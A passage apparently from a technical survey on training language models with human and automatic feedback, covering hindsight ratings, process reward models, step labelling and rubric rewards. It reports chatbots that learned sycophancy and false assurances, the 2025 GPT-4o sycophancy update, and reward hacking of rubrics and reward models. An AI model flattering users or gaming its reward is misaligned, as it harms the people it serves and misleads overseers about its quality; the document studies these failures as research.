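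Liang and colleagues tried this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. For each task, they collected 11,000 comparisons from Llama 3.1 70B, which played both the user and the world model. The baseline was the same training with feedback given before the outcome. These are the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO or with direct preference optimisation (DPO):

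| Feedback | Algorithm | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| With hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | **0.18** |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | **0.18** |
| With hindsight from a smaller simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Hindsight feedback made utility positive but lowered satisfaction considerably. A company that judged its chatbot by satisfaction alone would choose the version trained on immediate feedback, which harms its customers. In the other two tasks, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

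In the human study, the average rating of the chatbot trained with hindsight barely changed when people learned the outcome, from 3.69 to 3.71, while the rating of the chatbot trained without it fell by more than a point. The regret rate, measured by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product, was 23 per cent with hindsight training and 64 per cent without. The purchases were made up and participants learned the outcome within minutes, so the study provides little evidence about consequences that take months to appear.

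The training also affected performance on unrelated tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the average score was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after training on shopping tasks with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The simulator may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by creating false expectations. The smaller simulator in the last row of the table was less accurate but still produced positive utility, which supports their argument. They also compared the large simulator with people in ten shopping scenarios. Its preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time.

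This reply covers manipulation, but not every way of exploiting a simulator. If a simulator always predicts that cheap televisions will last ten years, a chatbot can learn to recommend them without misleading anyone. Agreement with people does not prevent this if they would make the same wrong prediction.

Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The simulated rater had learned only about products that customers bought, so it had no reason to give a lower rating for a false claim about a product they hadn't bought.

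For raters who see real outcomes, Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a comparison can miss. Suppose utility in each period varies by at most R, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before. After N periods of hindsight, the comparison misses at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

If a period is a month, R is 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two years. Shortly after a decision, most of the consequences that matter may not have happened yet.

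Developers could wait and ask real users again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations a second time. Trust changed at follow-up, mostly downwards (p = 0.045). The evidence for this change is weak, because the study was small and trust was one of six qualities rated, but the study shows that developers can collect later ratings in daily use.

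### Approval in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

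The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

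Short-term approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A trial like this is a poor check on training that relies on the same kind of approval. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

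The episode is a real case of the problem, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no comparison that tested each change separately, and it did not report what happened to users who followed the model's advice.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes how such harm could build up as repeated reassurance comforts people but weakens their ability to think critically or resolve conflicts. A user may sincerely approve of every reply and still be worse off after a year. More thumbs ratings of single replies would not reveal this, because each rating covers only a moment.

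### A fix that fails a month later

Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to speed up a slow page of sales figures. The agent reads the code, finds the slow calculation and changes the code to store the results in memory. It writes a test, runs it and submits the change. The new code never deletes the stored results. The test passes and a reviewer approves the fix, but a month later the server runs out of memory and the shop goes offline.

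When a response fails a test at the end, ratings of each step can show which step was at fault. They also shorten the delay between a step and its rating. Training still needs a rule for assigning credit. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-based version of GRPO in which a token's credit is the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a bad mark for step three also lowers the credit of steps one and two.

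But the test passed, and the reviewer may well approve all six steps. Their rating of step three would come earlier than a final verdict, so the delay between the rating and the crash would be even longer.

Step ratings could still help if they make the reviewer look more closely. Someone who has to judge step three on its own may ask when the stored results get deleted, which is easy to overlook when approving the whole change. The reviewer can catch this problem because the cause of the crash is visible in the code. If the shop had instead gone offline because a supplier unexpectedly changed its data format three weeks after the review, no rating given at review could have reflected that.

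| Feedback | Identifies step three | Reflects the crash |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict at review | No | Only if the reviewer foresees it |
| Step ratings at review | Only if the reviewer foresees the crash | Only if the reviewer foresees it |
| One score after a month | No | Yes |
| Step ratings after an investigation of the crash | Yes, if the investigation finds the cause | Yes |

Waiting a month makes credit assignment harder. By then, other programmers may have made dozens of changes, and the learner has to separate their effects from those of the agent's fix. The developers may also have replaced the model that wrote the fix.

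Simulated hindsight could shorten the wait. The shop could replay a month of visitors' requests on a test server in an hour and show the reviewer the result before asking for ratings. That would probably expose the memory problem, but not a change in the supplier's data that nobody thought to simulate.

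## Human feedback on steps and passages

Before a reviewer can rate step three of a fix, someone has to decide where that step begins and what counts as a fault in it. Researchers first worked out these choices in mathematics, where people mostly agree on what a wrong step is. They then tried something similar with long written answers, where raters mark passages and name the kind of error.

### Dividing and labelling a solution

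In mathematics, the layout usually determines what counts as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write one step per line, and labellers judged each line. Some other models start a new paragraph after every phrase, and others pack several inferences into one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, removed all line breaks from model-written solutions and had another language model insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete step. The division limits how precisely a label can locate an error. If steps four to six of the notebook solution formed a single paragraph, a label of "incorrect" would only narrow the error down to those three lines.

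OpenAI's labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Seeing a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had used a simpler scheme in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their raters saw a reference solution and looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

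Both teams stopped at the first error, partly because the correctness of later steps, such as "90 × 2.50 = 225" in the notebook solution, is hard to define. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the problem by labelling prefixes, a prefix being the solution up to and including a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. The notebook solution can therefore get three different sets of labels:

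| Convention | Steps 1 to 3 | Step 4 | Steps 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step by itself | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Stop at the first error | Correct | Incorrect | No label |
| Judge all the work so far | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Lightman and colleagues give two further reasons for stopping at the first error. First, recording where it occurs takes little more work than judging the whole solution, because without an answer key, a person has to look for a mistake either way. Second, stopping there keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, the step labels add only the position of the first error.

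Knowing where the first error occurs can add a lot of information. Suppose half of all ten-step solutions are correct, and in the rest the first error is equally likely to fall on any step. A reliable verdict on the whole solution provides 1 bit, while the step labels provide 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 10, or about 2.7 bits. On a hard problem where only one solution in 100 is correct, the verdict provides 0.08 bits and the step labels about 3.4. Real errors tend to come early, which lowers the step-label figures somewhat, but step labels still have the greatest advantage where most attempts fail.

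### From step labels to one score

To train a PRM, developers take a language model and teach it to predict the label at the end of each step. With two labels, the loss for a step is

−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the PRM's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. If the PRM gives the false line in the notebook solution a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. At 0.2 it is only 0.22. After training, the PRM can score every step of a finished solution in a single pass.

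To compare whole solutions, developers also need an aggregation rule, a function that turns the step scores into one number. The two common choices are the product and the minimum:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with no weak step | Twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | **0.98** |
| Short, with one doubtful step | Four steps at 0.99, one at 0.75 | **0.72** | 0.75 |

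The product favours the short solution and the minimum favours the long one. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Their labels support this interpretation because labelling stops at the first error, so the PRM learns only from steps whose predecessors are all acceptable. Each score therefore estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, and multiplying the scores estimates the probability that all the steps are correct.

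The same multiplication goes wrong if each score already covers all the work so far. Suppose a PRM assigns a 10 per cent chance of error to step one and none to the other nine, and so reports 0.9 after every step. The product is 0.35, although the PRM's estimate for the complete solution is 0.9. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a related pattern. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on automatic estimates of eventual success, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human labels or a language model's judgements.

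In Lightman and colleagues' tests, choosing between the product and the minimum made little difference. When they counted neutral steps as positive, the product gave 78.2 per cent accuracy and the minimum 77.6. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the product gave 77.4 per cent and the minimum 77.8.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They counted wrong final answers and also had people check the reasoning behind right ones. Their "trace error" is the share of right answers with at least one incorrect step. One model answer multiplied 6 face masks a day by 2 to get the right total for two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

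The most outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples, generated many solutions to each training problem and learned from those with the right final answer. The basic process-based model learned to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| What the model learned from | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
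|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on final answers gave faulty reasoning for far more of them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the trace error is 7.9 per cent for that model and 4.8 per cent for the other. If one rater is enough, the figures rise to 31.7 and 18.0 per cent.

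This comparison concerns demonstrations rather than ratings, since nobody had rated the steps of the model that imitated human solutions. Step ratings affect the results only through the PRM, whose advantage over the ORM is too small to distinguish from noise. The last two rows compare reinforcement learning on each reward model's scores, and again neither is clearly better.

One reason may be that the ORM had learned to check steps by itself. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. The PRM was also not independent of the ORM. The team had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they built the PRM by adjusting the trained ORM.

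They warn against expecting the same result in other tasks. In school arithmetic, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so detecting wrong steps helps a model predict whether the answer is right. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when a chatbot raises its ratings by manipulating the user. Training an ORM on those ratings would not teach it to penalise the manipulation.

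### Choosing among many solutions

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions.

Most of the labelled solutions were "convincing wrong answers", which the current process reward model (PRM) had scored highly even though their final answers were wrong. Such a solution is informative because the PRM must have misjudged at least one of its steps. In the main phase of collection, only 13 per cent of solutions reached the correct answer, but 74 per cent of the labelled steps were correct, so the PRM was still trained on many correct steps.

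In the best-of-N test, the language model wrote N solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked its final answer. With N = 1,860, the PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. It beat both the ORM and a majority vote at every N, and its lead grew with N. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy, unlike the PRM's, fell slightly as N rose, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scored too highly. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM was right 72.9 per cent of the time, the ORM 63.8 per cent and the majority vote 61.3 per cent.

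These results do not isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM had learned from about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, but they were random samples rather than convincing mistakes. Its labels also came from checking final answers, so it learned to approve lucky solutions. Repeating the human labelling under matched conditions would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM in place of people and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. The lucky notebook solution, which writes "200 − 120 = 90" but still arrives at €360, shows how the three kinds of labels differed:

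| Source of the label | Label for the lucky solution |
|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Correct |
| Large PRM, one verdict on the whole | Incorrect |
| Large PRM, step labels | Correct up to step three, incorrect at step four |

Step labels produced the best small reward models at every amount of data, followed by the large PRM's single label for each solution, then final-answer checks. The large PRM's single labels did better than final-answer checks because they better handled solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Since the large PRM also supplied the step labels, the further gain from those labels shows the value of knowing where the error is. This is the study's best evidence for step labels, although the labels came from a model that had itself learned from step labels.

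The researchers also used the large PRM to measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80 per cent of the solutions were the wrong ones it rated most convincing, and 20 per cent were the most convincing of the rest. They estimated that this active learning made each label worth about 2.6 labels on random solutions. Retraining the small PRM during collection, as they had done with human labellers, was unstable and brought no further gain.

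Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why they found a clear advantage for process supervision and Uesato and colleagues did not. In Lightman's experiments too, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, but the advantage appeared as the number of labelled solutions grew.

The study used the PRM to choose among solutions from a fixed model, not to train that model with reinforcement learning. Training on the PRM's scores would be a harder test, because the model could learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. The large PRM made some mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and both bags must end up with their original contents. A solution counted five ways to do this, one for each colour, and the PRM accepted the step. There are ten ways, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to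 choose from after Alice's move.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* tests whether a PRM can find a mistake, whereas best-of-N selection evaluates it by the answers it picks. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions from twelve language models, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error, if any, in each. A PRM must identify the same step, or report that there is no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that labels every solution correct scores zero.

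People found this task hard as well. Three experts first labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The remaining solutions are therefore easier to judge than model-written mathematics in general, so a PRM's score on them probably overstates how well it would judge such mathematics.

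The experts found an error in 3.5 per cent of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer, 18.8 per cent of those for MATH, and 51.8 per cent of those for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The assumption that wrong steps rarely lead to right answers therefore fits school arithmetic but not olympiad problems, at least for the models of 2024.

Zhang and colleagues then compared three sources of step labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each and tested it both ways:

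| Source of labels | Training examples | *ProcessBench* F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | **56.5** | 64.9% |
| A language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Automatic labels from final outcomes | 860,000 | 40.1 | **65.9%** |

Human labels were the best for finding errors but the worst for picking right answers. The differences in the last column are small, though, and a simple majority vote beat all three at 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lucky solutions. A PRM should give these solutions low scores, but doing so lowers its result on a test that checks only final answers. Some PRMs seem to have adapted to that test. In four public models, over 40 per cent of solutions received their lowest step score at the final step, where the answer usually appears, so these PRMs behaved much like ORMs.

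The main test in *Let's Verify Step by Step* checked only final answers, so the 78.2 per cent includes any solutions the PRM picked that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The result shows that step labels help find right answers, but it does not measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

The Qwen team's process reward models (PRMs), trained on examples where the automatic labels and a language model agreed on the first error, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench* with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. When a solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, even the larger model found the error only 58.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that reasons before it judges, scored 87.9 in 2024, so the weak results reflect a limit of PRMs that score steps directly, not of automatic checking in general.

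Human labels still have some value. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on an ordinary PRM by 9.2 per cent in the same training setup. But the strongest PRM in its comparison was still a Qwen model trained with far more process supervision. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

Newer tests cover other kinds of work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, collected 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic and had three annotators look for the first error in each. Existing PRMs, nearly all trained on mathematics, were much worse at finding errors there. They tended to overlook mistakes, while general language models tended to report mistakes that did not exist. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes VisualProcessBench, which has 26,950 human step labels on problems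 with images. *GPRM* (2026) uses a test built from the trajectories of AI agents, including online shopping agents. A model being tested must find the earliest critical error and sometimes the part of the agent responsible for it.

### Useless steps and corrected mistakes

These tests all assume that a step is either correct or incorrect. If we added the line "Three fifths of 200 is also 120" after step two of the notebook solution, it would be true but contribute nothing.

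OpenAI's labellers would have called the extra line neutral. The researchers allowed this label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. In an early phase of collection, labellers chose among alternative next steps, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. Lightman and colleagues nevertheless counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, while the evaluation on VisualProcessBench excludes them. If a PRM gives the extra line 0.98, the product of the step scores falls by 2 per cent and the minimum may not change.

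In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested redundancy directly by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to include faults such as unnecessary steps or circular arguments. The larger Qwen PRM averaged 73.9 on false or inconsistent steps but only 50.4 on redundant ones, where people scored 80.2. Part of this gap reflects the training labels. A PRM trained to give true steps high scores should also give them to redundant steps, unless the labels distinguish whether a step makes progress from whether it is true.

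Step labels can penalise a solution that corrects its own mistake. Suppose the model writes "200 − 120 = 90", continues with "Wait, that should be 80", and solves the rest properly. Labellers who stop at the first error never reach the correction. Labellers who judge each step by whether all the work so far is correct will mark every later step as incorrect. If a process reward model gives the false line 0.05, the whole solution can score at most 0.05, whether its score is the product of the step scores or their minimum.

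Reasoning models often correct their own errors. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model corrected along the way.

| PRM | Accuracy, no errors | Accuracy, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
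| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

They propose two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. Under these rules, only the false line in the example would be incorrect. A PRM trained on labels that a language model assigned under these rules picked the right answer for 81.6 per cent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8 per cent for the next-best PRM. It used the score of the last step as the score for the whole solution.

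The rules suit reasoning that nobody acts on until it is finished, but they suit agents less well. If the shop's agent emails the figure of 90 notebooks to a supplier at step four, a correction at step five does not undo the email. Labels for agents therefore have to distinguish mistakes that a later step can repair from those it cannot.

Automatic labelling can make the reverse error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step may get a positive label because the model later corrects it and reaches the right answer.

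### Feedback by passage and by kind of error

Outside mathematics, a passage can be false, irrelevant or both, and a single label would not show which. Feedback can be more frequent, with a verdict on each passage, or more specific, with separate verdicts on qualities such as truth and relevance. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

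| | One verdict on the whole answer | A verdict on each part |
|---|---|---|
| **One criterion** | Ordinary RLHF | PRM |
| **Several criteria** | Rubric | Wu and colleagues |

Their first experiment changed only the timing of the reward. It trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue risky prompts without toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. In one version, the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, so both versions rank finished texts in the same order. The toxicity of the worst of four texts per prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single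 reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. As with the redistribution methods, training worked better when the same judgement arrived earlier.

The second experiment used human feedback on long answers to factual questions. Raters had the source passages in front of them, so they could check what they read. They marked stretches of text with three kinds of error:

- Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, which the researchers then recorded for each sub-sentence, a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons.
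- Facts that were wrong or that the sources did not support, recorded for each sentence.
- Missing information, recorded for the whole answer.

The researchers chose these units because raters seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sub-sentence or sentence contained one. Raters also agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better, because the error types were defined more concretely. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers in pairs.

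Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. At the end of each unit, the language model receives

sum over the error types k that apply to that unit of w_k · R_k

where R_k is the reward model's score, +1 or −1 for the first two types, and w_k is a weight. As in ordinary RLHF, they subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. In their example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer begins by claiming that it takes longer, which is relevant but false, so the first sentence earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. It earns 0.3 + 0.5, plus 0.3 for the completeness of the answer, or 1.1 in all. The learner can now tell which sentence to change and what is wrong with it.

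People compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary RLHF on preferences from the same group of raters. They preferred its answers in 30.5 per cent of cases and the other model's in 24.5 per cent, with 45 per cent ties. On completeness, they preferred it in 19.5 per cent of cases and the other model in 9.5 per cent. It also made fewer errors of fact and relevance, whereas ordinary RLHF had made relevance worse than before training. The overall lead is modest for 200 questions, but the other model had trained directly on overall preferences and might have been expected to win. The experiment changed both the timing and the criteria of the feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed.

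Separate criteria still have to be combined, and they can conflict. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the sources, and its answers grew from about 102 to 179 words or word pieces. Without the factual reward, it answered directly but made up more. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third, but the share of sentences judged factual fell from 86 to 76 per cent. A rater who gives one overall preference makes these trade-offs without stating them. Here the developers set them explicitly in advance, but that doesn't establish which trade-off users want.

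### Rubrics as rewards

Most recent work on separate criteria uses rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the simplest case, a rubric with one criterion. With several, a typical reward is

R = (sum over all criteria of w_k · z_k) / (sum of all w_k)

where z_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not.

A rubric for the slow sales page might give 4 points for speed, 4 for deleting stored results and 2 for including a test. In the case of the shop that went offline, the second criterion would have led the judge directly to the fault, though the third would not have helped. A rubric can help a judge find a fault without dividing the work into steps, if its writer thinks of the right criterion.

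Combining the verdicts into one number loses much of this detail. If each includes a test, a fast fix that never deletes its stored results and a slow fix that deletes them both score 0.6. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method borrowed from educational testing. The method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad, then infers the answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts instead of adding up fixed points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score across four datasets by 1.7 points over standard GRPO. With only the more informative half of the criteria, the method came within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric.

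*RISE-RL* (2026) uses the separate verdicts to decide what the model should work on. It multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers in a group that fail it to get that criterion's priority. If two of eight fixes are too slow, seven never delete their stored results and one has no test, weights of 4, 4 and 2 give priorities of 8, 28 and 2. The model then gets targeted guidance on the highest-priority criteria, in this case deletion.

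*CoCA* (2026) explains that the usual method combines all of a rubric's verdicts into one reward and gives every token the same credit. Even with 20 criteria, that reward doesn't show which part of an answer failed, any more than a thumbs up does. *CoCA* also describes an alternative in which a copy of the model is given the rubric and its predictions guide the original model token by token.

The verdicts can also be wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing better work, as overfitting to a brittle rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) checks for one failure by removing the evidence a criterion requires and seeing whether the judge still gives credit. If a judge still awards 2 points for including a test after someone has deleted the test from the fix, training on those points doesn't teach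 the model to write tests.

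## Step scores computed from final outcomes

PRM800K took about 800,000 human judgements, and it covers only competition mathematics. Where a program can check the final answer, developers can get step scores without human labels. They can have a model finish a solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer, or they can infer the scores statistically from finished solutions. Either way, the only outside information is whether the final answers are right.

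### Completing a solution from each step

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they cut the solution off after that step and have a language model, the completer, write K completions. A program then checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions with K = 8.

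Suppose a completer solves the notebook problem half the time from a correct beginning, and one time in ten after the false line "200 − 120 = 90". A soft label based on K completions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true success rate, which gives 0.18 for p = 0.5 and K = 8. The estimated effect of a step is the difference between two such labels, so a harmless step can easily appear to raise or lower the chance of success by 0.25. Halving these errors takes four times as many completions.

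Hard labels have a different problem, because one completion that recovers from the false line is enough to label it "correct". The chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, with eight completions and 97 per cent with 32. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of school arithmetic by hand and compared these labels with the automatic ones. With their largest completer, hard labels matched the hand labels 86 per cent of the time at K = 4 but less often at higher K, which the researchers attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept improving as K grew. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, though, and the researchers used hard labels because they made training easier.

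At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. Those from later steps are shorter, so the total is roughly 36 full solutions' worth of text. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that collecting step labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computing as training an outcome reward model (ORM).

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) needs fewer completions because it uses a binary search to find the first error. The search samples completions from the middle of a failed solution, then moves to the later half if any succeed and to the earlier half if none do. Ten steps then need at most four checks, or 32 completions. But a completion can recover from an error by luck and send the search past it. In the notebook example, the first check comes after step five, and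 there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one completion does this.

Even noisy labels can be useful. Wang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, then used their PRM to choose among them. The PRM picked a correct answer for 44.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ORM and 39.4 per cent for a majority vote. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6 to 31.3 per cent with the ORM's rewards and to 33.0 per cent with step rewards.

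### A chance of success, not a verdict on the step

The share of successful completions depends on which model completes the solution. A strong model might correct the mistake of adding 120 and 90 to get 200 and reach the right answer in nine of ten completions, which would give the false line a soft label of 0.9. A weak model might never finish a correct but difficult proof, so a sound first step would get 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. Training a PRM on rollout labels makes it partly a value model.

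Their comparison of label sources supports this. Human labels did best overall on *ProcessBench*, but the order changes with the difficulty of the problems:

| Source of labels | F1, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | F1, olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Correct Omni-MATH solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.2 | **44.3** | 86.3% |
| A language model's verdicts | 60.9 | 36.1 | **95.4%** |
| Rollouts | **74.0** | 19.8 | 54.4% |

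Rollout labels were the best source for school arithmetic, where a completer can usually reach the right answer from a correct step. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on these labels rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, as one would expect if the completer often failed after correct steps. The PRM trained on human labels transferred best to the harder sets, even though those labels covered only problems from MATH.

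Wang and colleagues found instead that their automatic labels beat the human labels in PRM800K. They tested the choice of right answers rather than the detection of errors, and Zhang and colleagues also found human labels slightly behind at choosing right answers. The two datasets also differed in more than how they were labeled. PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4, while the solutions to be ranked came from Llama models, and the automatic dataset was four times larger.

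Rollouts and an AI judge make different mistakes, so developers can use each to check the other. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods agreed on where the error was, about 40 per cent of the 860,000. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *SCAN* (2025) instead tries to remove noise from the rollout labels, and *StepWiser* (2025) uses labels based on final answers to train a model that judges steps.

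### Why progress works as a reward

A learner could use the chance of success itself as the reward for each step, or the change in that chance. Let μ be the policy that completes the solution. Q^μ(s, a) is the average reward still to come if the learner takes action a in state s and μ does the rest. V^μ(s) is the average if μ also chooses the action. The advantage is the difference:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

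In a written solution with a single reward R at the end, the advantage of a step is simply the change in V across it. Over a whole solution of H steps, these changes add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − V_{H−1}) = R − V₀

where V₀ is the chance of success before the first step. It was 0.5 in the notebook problem, so the step scores of the solution that ends at €382.50 add up to 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and those of the lucky solution to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. V₀ depends on the problem but not on the solution. Subtracting it leaves the ranking of solutions unchanged, however good or bad the completer is.

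*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) connects this to potential-based reward shaping, an older technique for giving a learner earlier rewards. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. These additions cancel in the same way, as long as Φ is zero after the end. A poor choice of Φ may slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. The advantage is the shaped reward when Φ is V^μ.

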